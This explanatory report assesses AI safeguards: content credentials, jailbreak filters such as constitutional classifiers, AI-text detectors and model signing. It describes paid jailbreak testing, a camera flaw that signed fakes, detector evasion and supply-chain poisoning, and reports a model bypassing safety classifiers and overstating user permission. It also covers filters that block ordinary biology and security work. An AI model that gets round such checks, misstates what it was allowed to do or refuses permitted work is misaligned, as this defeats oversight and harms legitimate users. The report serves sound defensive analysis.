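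In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, used the results to work out what each platform was looking for. OpenAI and Google put signed C2PA records in their files, while Meta's AI tool writes an unsigned tag in an older IPTC format.

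| Platform | Reads signed C2PA records? | Reads the unsigned IPTC tag? | AI posts labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | No | 67% |
| Pinterest | OpenAI's, but not Google's | Yes | 67% |
| YouTube | OpenAI's, at least | No | About half |
| TikTok | Unclear | No | About a third |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Yes | 15 of 105 (14%) |

LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognized output from OpenAI and Meta but couldn't interpret Google's more complex records. Each platform missed one of the three AI companies, which fits a score of two-thirds. Most of that loss came from mismatched formats, which engineers can fix with existing technology. Meta, which sits on the steering committee of the group that writes the C2PA standard, could have helped by adding C2PA records to its own AI images.

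IPTC recommends that AI tools write both the signed record and the unsigned tag, so that every platform can read at least one. This would raise the scores quickly, but anyone can add, change or delete an unsigned tag. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that platforms could spread manipulated information if they display unsigned data. A platform that reads both should at least show users which kind it found.

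The audits also used only tools whose makers cooperate to some degree. If those three companies' tools made 60% of the AI images on LinkedIn, a 67% success rate would mean 40% of all AI images there got a label.

Indicator hasn't published another audit of the platforms since March, so it isn't clear how much has changed. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. From January 2027, California's law will require large platforms to look for provenance data in uploads, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it.

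Records are also rare on ordinary websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a regular crawl that had analyzed 6,845 images by July 1, 2026, and found records on 15 of them, or 0.22%. The share was 0.09% in May, but a rise based on so few images means little. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own site. Two records failed the check, one because the image had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired. None of the signers (OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva) was a camera maker.

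### How a false image got a valid signature

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera through a firmware update, as part of a service aimed mainly at media organizations. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an image file already on the memory card. He generated an AI picture of a pug flying an airplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and loaded it as one of the exposures. The camera signed an exact copy of the fake as its own photograph (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025).

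Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, suspended the service and told customers it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel quoted Horshack as saying Nikon had done everything it could. But cameras that already had a certificate could still sign photos until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Checking tools also kept accepting the canceled certificates, because C2PA's software didn't look up cancellations by default. When Horshack forced the lookup, his fakes failed the check.

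Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that months after Nikon had canceled the certificates, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid. Another tool rejected the signature, but neither showed that the certificates had been canceled. Both tools had passed C2PA's conformance program, which certifies products that follow the standard, but the standard makes checking for canceled certificates optional.

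A false signature of this kind does much more harm than a missing record. So few pictures have records that the lack of one is hardly evidence of anything, and people judge the picture as they would have before C2PA existed. Suppose a photo desk receives 1,000 pictures and publishes the signed ones without further checks. If 400 genuine pictures lose their records, editors have 400 more pictures to check by hand. If one fake has a valid signature, they publish it, and the signature makes it harder to convince readers afterward that it was fake.

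A flaw in a signing system also harms honest signers. When Nikon invalidated the certificates because of a flaw in one camera model, it told customers that the credentials on their existing photographs could no longer prove where the pictures came from. This affected every photographer who had adopted the service early.

Attackers can also use credentials to discredit real pictures, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone could make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph with an AI tool that accurately records its use. A platform that reduced that record to an "AI" label would make a real event look invented. Young and colleagues recommend that tools for checking credentials show which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the earlier version.

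#### Other flaws in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, also examined C2PA's design. They found that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a record without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. The standard also lets a signer leave parts of a file outside the hash, so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored each photo's location in one of these parts, and the researchers gave one photo a false location, which a certified tool then displayed.

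Content credentials can also fail without any attack. A picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its credential check in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

C2PA partly answers the criticism about expiry, because signers can add timestamps later if the certificate is still valid. The two sides disagree more directly about certification. C2PA says its conformance program allows for third-party testing, while Golaszewski and colleagues say that companies largely report their own compliance and that nobody examines the product's behavior or source code. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend against using C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until these faults are fixed. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel phone adopted some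 of their suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the rest.

### Privacy and running costs

A record that proves where a photograph came from can also expose the person who took it. Nikon's manual lists the photographer among the details its cameras can record. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then captures footage of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously.

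Durable credentials could make her problem worse. An ordinary record is easy to delete, which protects her. But if the software has also stored the record in a repository and watermarked the footage, deleting the metadata may not be enough. C2PA lets repository operators set their own privacy policies. The safest arrangement is for software to leave out personal identity unless the user adds it to a particular file, and for news organizations to sign in their own name.

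Privacy also explains why the standard doesn't require tools to look up canceled certificates. Under the permitted method, a tool checks one certificate at a time with its issuer, so the issuer can learn that somebody is examining a file signed with that certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues propose letting tools download a complete list of canceled certificates, which would reveal much less. C2PA forbids such lists. This looks like the easiest serious flaw to fix, because browsers and other software have used lists of this kind for years.

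Most of the burden falls on organizations, not viewers. Signers need certificates, a timestamp service and a way to replace both when something goes wrong. To get a product certified, a company must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that the product complies. For platforms, Goedecke points to storage, since a record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, records on a billion images would take up 100 terabytes, not counting copies.

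Computing costs are small by comparison. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million images costs $0.66 to $2.81. A platform could save storage by reading the record when a file is uploaded and keeping only the label, but users who downloaded the picture could then not check the record themselves.

### Proving that a newsroom's photographs are genuine

A news organization can benefit from signing its photographs even if no platform cooperates, because it chooses its cameras and editing software and can keep the signed originals. If somebody claims that one of its pictures is AI-generated, it can publish the original with its credentials intact, even if every copy on social media has lost them. The signature shows that nobody altered the file after the camera or the photo desk signed it, which an unsigned original can't show.

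Camera makers are building products for this use. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organizations a system that issues certificates, applies timestamps and verifies a picture's history, at first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Poynter reports that news and human rights investigators have started testing similar techniques on evidence of war crimes. In August 2026, 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* reported that a test version of Apple's iPhone software referred to an upcoming feature for authenticating photographs, which may give ordinary witnesses the option too.

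Golaszewski and colleagues' warning against using C2PA in journalism applies most strongly to pictures from strangers. An editor who trusts an unknown sender's photograph only because a camera signed it has no other protection against another flaw like Nikon's. The warning applies less strongly when the editor knows the photographer, has the original file and can ask for the frames taken before and after it. The C2PA record then adds to the newsroom's other evidence, and a fault in the record doesn't undermine the rest.

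Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, because anyone who controls the device may be able to tamper with it. They want manufacturers to put the signing process inside secure hardware. C2PA's certificates can now record how well a device protects its signing process, so a photo desk can give less weight to pictures from less secure devices.

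Content credentials are worth keeping for this use, and worth repairing. A newsroom should timestamp every record, store the originals, and use checking software that looks up canceled certificates. It should also plan for when a camera maker invalidates its certificates. There is little public evidence on how often credentials have settled a dispute over a photograph, so the case for keeping them rests on their modest cost and on a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone else's participation.

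### Spotting fakes in a feed

Credentials are a poor way to find fakes among pictures from millions of strangers, because deceivers can avoid them, just as they can avoid watermarks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that, to deter people from removing credentials, a platform would have to treat a missing one as suspicious. If social feeds resembled the sites in IPTC's crawl, this rule would flag 998 of every 1,000 pictures.

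Even with much wider adoption, a missing record wouldn't be enough to show that a picture is fake. Suppose 90% of genuine pictures kept a valid record, and 1% of a feed of 10,000 pictures were fakes without one. The feed would contain 100 fakes and 990 genuine pictures without a record, so only about one in eleven pictures without a record would be fake. The other ten would be genuine pictures taken on older phones, stripped of their metadata by a service, or posted by people with good reason to hide who they are.

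Platforms should therefore rely less on credentials to stop fakes but keep reading them. A record from an AI company is an easy and reliable basis for labeling a picture as AI-generated when the person posting it wasn't trying to hide anything. Such labels slightly raise trust in unlabeled pictures, so a platform shouldn't imply that it has checked those pictures and found them genuine. The quickest improvement would be to read the signed records of all the major AI companies, which seems practical given LinkedIn's score.

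Labels that present a picture as a real photograph need a much stricter rule. The Nikon case shows how a single camera flaw could put YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice on a fake. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. For a platform, this would mean withholding the notice unless the signature is valid, the certificate hasn't been canceled and the device protects its signing key well. Many genuine photographs would then appear without the notice, but so do the great majority of pictures, which have no record at all.

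## Are imperfect classifiers worth keeping?

Unlike watermarks and content credentials, classifiers don't need cooperation from whoever made the content, so a developer or a school can start using one on its own. But they make mistakes, and whom those mistakes harm depends on what the classifier is used for.

Some classifiers act as filters on a chatbot, blocking requests and answers that look dangerous. Missing a dangerous request or answer puts the public at risk, while a false alarm leaves a user with a worse answer or none. Other classifiers detect AI-written text. If a detector misses an AI-written essay, one student gets away with cheating, but if it flags an honest essay, the student may face a disciplinary hearing. A developer can therefore accept many false alarms from a weapons filter, while a school can accept hardly any from a detector.

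### How a filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the design that Anthropic has since built on. The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual refusal training then writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers.

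Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add a lot of ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms, then fine-tune language models on the whole collection. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list, generate new examples and train again.

The 2025 system used two filters around the main model. One read the user's request, and the other estimated after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, cutting the answer off if the estimate crossed a threshold. The rest of the software has to stop the output as soon as the filter flags it. During testing, an implementation error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged.

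Filters of this kind work alongside the model's own trained refusals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of seven safeguards, a guard model, which is a simpler filter of a related type, provided nearly all the protection.

### What filters stop and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

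That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then trained a more permissive version and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the filters and more than 95% with them. The filters increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The results from human attackers therefore come from the prototype, not from the version with these modest increases in refusals and computing.

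*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless by itself. The successor also needs much less compute because it adds a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a full filter. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

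| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaks found by paid attackers | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, full filter if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

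A serious break here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The newest design adds less than 1% to the computing bill, down from about a quarter for the 2025 design.

The other gains are less certain. The last two systems had one break in 198,000 attempts and five in 569,000, so few that chance could explain the difference. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they measured the 2025 design themselves, it refused 0.073%.

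Determined attackers still get through, as experts outside the paid program did when they used automated tools against the third system in the table.

The probe is an example of a weaker layer worth adding because it makes different mistakes. Used alone, it flagged more harmless science questions than the full filters did. But its scores were less correlated with a full filter's scores than two full filters' scores were with each other, so the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone. Few developers have published checks of whether their layers fail together.

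### Researchers whose work looks dangerous

False alarms don't fall evenly, so a filter that refuses only 0.05% of all requests, or one in 2,000, can still refuse a much larger share of requests from people whose legitimate work most resembles misuse. For example, if life scientists sent one request in every 1,000, a filter that refused half of their requests and no one else's would have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%.

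Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how heavy that burden can be. Its filters covered cybersecurity and biology, and a weaker Claude model usually answered the requests they blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

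An unsigned outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43.

| Subject (15 questions each) | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
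| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With 15 questions per subject, the percentages are rough. Anthropic has also changed the filter since, so anyone quoting them now would need to repeat the test. Still, a filter that blocks every high-school biology question is reacting to the subject and can't be distinguishing coursework from weapons research.

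In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology filter with advice from outside experts. In Anthropic's own testing, the change cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now get through. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

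Better training can't remove all of these errors, because some legitimate work involves the same steps as misuse, and a filter has no information beyond the request about who is asking or why. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

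Security researchers had similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, on Developpez.com, reported that tasks as simple as analyzing code set off the filters, so Fable 5 wouldn't have been much use to a defender who reads suspicious code all day.

#### Blocking what other models already do

How much protection a filter adds also depends on what people can get elsewhere. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

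Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic had an interest in making the incident look minor. But if its tests are right, the new filter inconvenienced programmers without keeping anything from attackers that they couldn't get from a cheaper model.

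The company justifies such overblocking as a "safety margin". It sets the filter to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who slips slightly past the boundary gets only harmless help. This makes sense when the help beyond the margin is dangerous and hard to get elsewhere, but it has no purpose when free models already do the task well.

#### Limits that users couldn't see

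Fable 5 also launched with restrictions on helping people develop advanced language models, and users couldn't tell when these applied. Fortune (2026) reported that open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected. A spokesperson apologized, saying "we made the wrong tradeoff," and Anthropic made the restrictions visible. It also warned that false alarms might rise while it refined the filters.

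Hidden restrictions do more harm than open refusals. A researcher who knows that a filter was triggered can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. Otherwise, they may conclude that the model can't do the task, or publish a misleading measurement of its abilities. The developer also misses complaints that would have shown where the filter goes wrong.

Even visible filters affect work that seems unrelated to the danger. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, were the same model with and without the strong filters. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity filters triggered on unrelated tasks.

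### Filters as a condition of public access

Anthropic at first considered Mythos-class models too dangerous for the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. The filters made the release possible, and Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch.

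The arrangement continued with version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model to all users. Mythos is for verified organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research. The two cost the same, but by default Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety.

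If Anthropic dropped the filters, most people would get a less capable model for everything, not an unfiltered Mythos, so the filter's false alarms should be weighed against that alternative. A user who loses the stronger model on 5% of requests still has it for the other 95%, and is better off even with a clumsy filter. A biologist who triggers the filter on nearly every request gains almost nothing from Fable and depends on the verification program working. Verification suits a hospital laboratory or a security firm better than a student or a hobbyist who hunts for bugs alone.

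The filters have become less intrusive. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, so the filters had little effect there. But the 55% and the earlier 85% are both relative reductions, so they don't show how many legitimate requests still fail, which a researcher choosing a tool would want to know.

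#### When public access depends on one layer

If a product can be released only with a filter, a flaw in the filter also becomes a reason to withdraw the product. After the Amazon report, every user lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a technique that, by Anthropic's account, exposed nothing unusual. There was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it needs and how easily others can find it. The first criterion is close to marginal protection, but it applies to a jailbreak instead of a safeguard layer. If regulators and developers had shared such a scale in June, the Amazon technique would probably have scored low.

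Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, its report on the model's testing, describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The consequences of a break also depend on which model the attacker reaches. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model that takes over blocked requests. The attackers therefore didn't get the capabilities that the filter was there to protect.

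Sometimes the model, rather than the user, gets around a filter. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 system card that the model occasionally bypassed safety classifiers or faulty permission checks during internal use, and that it sometimes exaggerated what the user had allowed. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, but they are a reason to run some checks that the model cannot influence.

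#### Describing a weak layer accurately

In December 2026, Anthropic gave a useful example of how to present a weak layer. Its interpretability team has built tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text. In "Interpretability team priorities update", Jack Lindsey wrote that these tools form the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

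That statement requires no extra resources. It credits the monitors with what they catch and warns others against relaxing a different check because of them.

#### Keeping and narrowing the filters

Filters are worth keeping on models that can give unusual help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. They stop most attempts to get that help, now cost very little to run, and benefit a developer without waiting for competitors to adopt them. Their protection is temporary, though, because open models soon catch up, as AISI found, and a filter cannot block help that people can get from a model they download.

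Developers should keep narrowing the filters after launch. Once a freely available model can do a task equally well, blocking harmless requests related to that task no longer improves safety. Developers should also publish refusal rates by field, measured on questions from working biologists and security researchers, because a rate for all traffic doesn't show how often the filters refuse the people most affected by false alarms.

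### Why OpenAI withdrew its text detector

Detectors of AI-written text have a worse history. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing its low accuracy. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught only 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, so a flag less than tripled the odds that a text was AI-written. At those rates, in a class where one essay in ten came from a chatbot, only about a quarter of the flags would have been right.

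Other early detectors were unfair as well as inaccurate. A Stanford team found in 2023 that seven of them wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language often use simpler, more predictable words.

Universities began switching detectors off. Vanderbilt disabled the one built into Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that the 1% error rate the company claimed would have meant about 750 wrongful flags. It also objected that Turnitin didn't explain in detail how the tool worked. Curtin University in Australia switched the same feature off from January 2026.

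### How accurate detectors are now

The best detectors have become much better since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), compared three commercial detectors and a free one. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, so that none could be AI-written, and had four AI models write a matching passage for each.

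Epoch AI, a research organization, tested newer versions of the same three products in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published bloggers, novelists and scientists. It then had three newer AI models write from a short prompt, and again in the style of a particular author after reading five samples of that author's work.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged, 2025 test | AI text missed, 2025 test | Human text wrongly flagged, 2026 test | Plain AI text missed, 2026 test | Style-imitating AI text missed, 2026 test |
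|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1% to 3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3% to 37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The 2025 figures use a cut-off halfway up each product's scale, and the ranges cover the four AI models. The free detector, an older model called RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 95% of human passages at that cut-off, so AI detectors range from very effective to barely working.

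A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use. Zero mistakes in 1,992 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%, and zero in 495 with up to about 0.6%. Jabarian and Imas suggest that buyers first set a cap on false positives and then compare how much AI text each detector misses under it. Pangram missed only about 1% of the AI text from most models, even under a cap of one false positive in 10,000. But a sample of 1,992 is too small to check a cap that strict, and a cap of 0.5% would be better supported.

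Error rates also don't carry over well from one kind of writing to another. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages in one test and 4% in the other. Most of its errors in the second test were on published fiction, where it flagged one passage in ten. Neither test included student essays. Both also left out Turnitin, the detector Vanderbilt rejected, so the good results can't show that it has become reliable.

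#### What gets past a detector

AI text that imitates somebody's style is harder to catch. Pangram missed a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing, and nearly half of those written by Google's Gemini. A student could try this by pasting a few old essays into a prompt. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

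A watermark might catch some imitations that a detector misses, because it depends on which tokens the model chooses and not on the style of the output.

### Ten thousand honest essays

Small error rates matter because schools check so much honest work. If a university runs a detector with a 1% false-positive rate over 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, the detector will wrongly flag about 100 of them.

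A flag is weaker evidence against a student when fewer students submit AI-written essays. If the university also receives 1,000 AI-written essays and the detector catches 90% of them, there are 900 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so one flag in ten is wrong. If only 200 are AI-written, the detector catches 180, and the 100 wrong flags make up more than a third of the total, though each flag looks the same to the teacher.

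A student who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful flag at a 1% error rate, and about a 4% chance at 0.1%, if the errors are independent. But a detector may repeatedly misclassify the same student's essays, in which case fewer students are wrongly flagged and those students are flagged more often. A teacher who doesn't know this may mistake repeated flags for independent evidence of cheating.

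An accused student also has few ways to contest the result. A detector returns a score from a private formula, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the copied source, which anyone can compare with the essay. The company can update the formula at any time, so a later check might give a different result. Lower error rates reduce the number of students in this position but don't help those who are still accused.

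### Where a text detector is useful

Detectors are worth keeping where a mistake does little harm and nobody faces punishment. A shopping site can use one to decide which reviews a moderator should read first, and a researcher can estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written, correcting for known error rates as with watermarks. Very short texts need more caution. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words, and Originality.ai returned no score for some short passages.

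Universities should give AI-writing detectors less weight when judging students. Vanderbilt's decision to turn off its detector was reasonable, because the only false-positive rate it had came from the seller and was too high for the number of papers involved. A university that wants to keep a detector can easily check it on essays submitted before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, which a chatbot is unlikely to have written. If the detector flags none of 3,000 such essays, its false-positive rate on that kind of work is probably below 0.1%. The university should repeat the check whenever the seller updates the product, and check essays by non-native speakers separately, since a low overall rate could hide a high one for that group.

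Even with a rate that low, a flag should only lead a teacher to ask how the student wrote the essay and to look at notes, drafts or the document's editing history. Jabarian and Imas observe that some uses of AI, such as correcting grammar, may be acceptable and hard to tell apart from other uses. If the conversation and the drafts turn up no other evidence, the university should drop the matter, because the flag alone can't distinguish that student from the honest students the detector wrongly flags.

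## Is model signing worth keeping when few people verify signatures?

A digital signature check gives a definite answer, unlike a classifier, which returns an estimate. The check fails if even one byte of a model's files differs from what the developer signed. Model signing is a weak safeguard because hardly anyone seems to run the check.

### How signing works

NVIDIA, IBM and Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets, all use a method developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. A free tool called model-signing carries out the steps:

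1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. These include the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the configuration files.
2. It lists each file and its hash in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest, either with a private key or through Sigstore.
4. The tool saves the signature as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
5. Before loading the model, a user runs the tool again. It checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

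Sigstore replaces the stored key with a short-lived certificate, as it does for PyPI's attestations. Developers can get a certificate by logging in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Entries can be added to Sigstore's public log but not changed, so developers who monitor it can spot signatures that somebody else made in their name. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) recommends that they do so.

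The user has to tell the tool whose signature to expect. For Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives an IBM email address and the company's own login service. Otherwise, a valid signature would show only that somebody signed the files, and that could be an attacker.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who published a model, but not whether the model is safe or its training data was clean. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that people can't tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and find out only by running it. If a saboteur corrupts the training data before the developer signs the model, the corrupted model will still have a valid signature.

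*Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) bases trust on the signer's identity. Users decide which signers to believe, and trust a signer less if a signed claim turns out to be false. This deters a company with a reputation from signing false claims, but not someone with a new account.

A signature also covers only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on the templates and settings around a model, which works because developers often sign only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, and the OpenSSF format allows this.

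Compressed copies are a harder problem. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and the company that trained the model often didn't make it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on the original weights doesn't cover this file. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it. To confirm that the copy was made from the original, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same bytes.

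Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. None recorded the software environment that produced the files, which a checker needs. They then tried to rebuild the files from four repositories that disclosed more than most, but the published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After working out two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Better record-keeping could therefore close much of this gap for recent models, though an older release in the same study didn't match.

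### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere have adopted signing too.

The best count of signatures on Hugging Face is old, based on uploads from 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites for ordinary software.

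| Registry | Policy on signing | Uploads signed | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged, then dropped in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.06% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, developers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (recorded changes to a repository), and only 296 of those signatures were valid. These signatures use an older method that covers individual changes rather than the whole model, so a repository can contain both signed and unsigned changes. Hugging Face does not publish developers' public keys and declined the researchers' request for them, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own "verified" mark.

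The study predates the OpenSSF tool, and nobody appears to have published a newer count. There is also no public figure for how many people verify model signatures, but evidence from ordinary software suggests few do. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, simulated a compromised download site to test 25 of the programs that developers use to download other people's code. Only one, the program for the Go language, verified signatures by default, and another six could do so after extra configuration.

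Software for AI models is no further along. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with known checksums but leaves users to verify signatures themselves. To do so, they have to find the exact version, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. In July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checks inside PyTorch, a leading framework for building and running models, as a future possibility.

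### What an unchecked signature is good for

Gaynor argues in *Signatures are like backups* that a signature nobody verifies provides no assurance, like a backup nobody has restored. This is right at the moment of download, because a tampered model loads just as easily with an unchecked signature file beside it as without one.

Signatures can still help after something goes wrong. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package on PyPI. The first versions came from the project's own automated release process and had valid attestations, so checking them would not have stopped the attack. But PyPI (2024) reports that the attestations and Sigstore's log showed which process had published those versions. Investigators could then concentrate on the source code and the build, and found the attackers had tampered with files stored for reuse between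 builds. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a later batch had no attestations because the attackers had uploaded it with a stolen access token.

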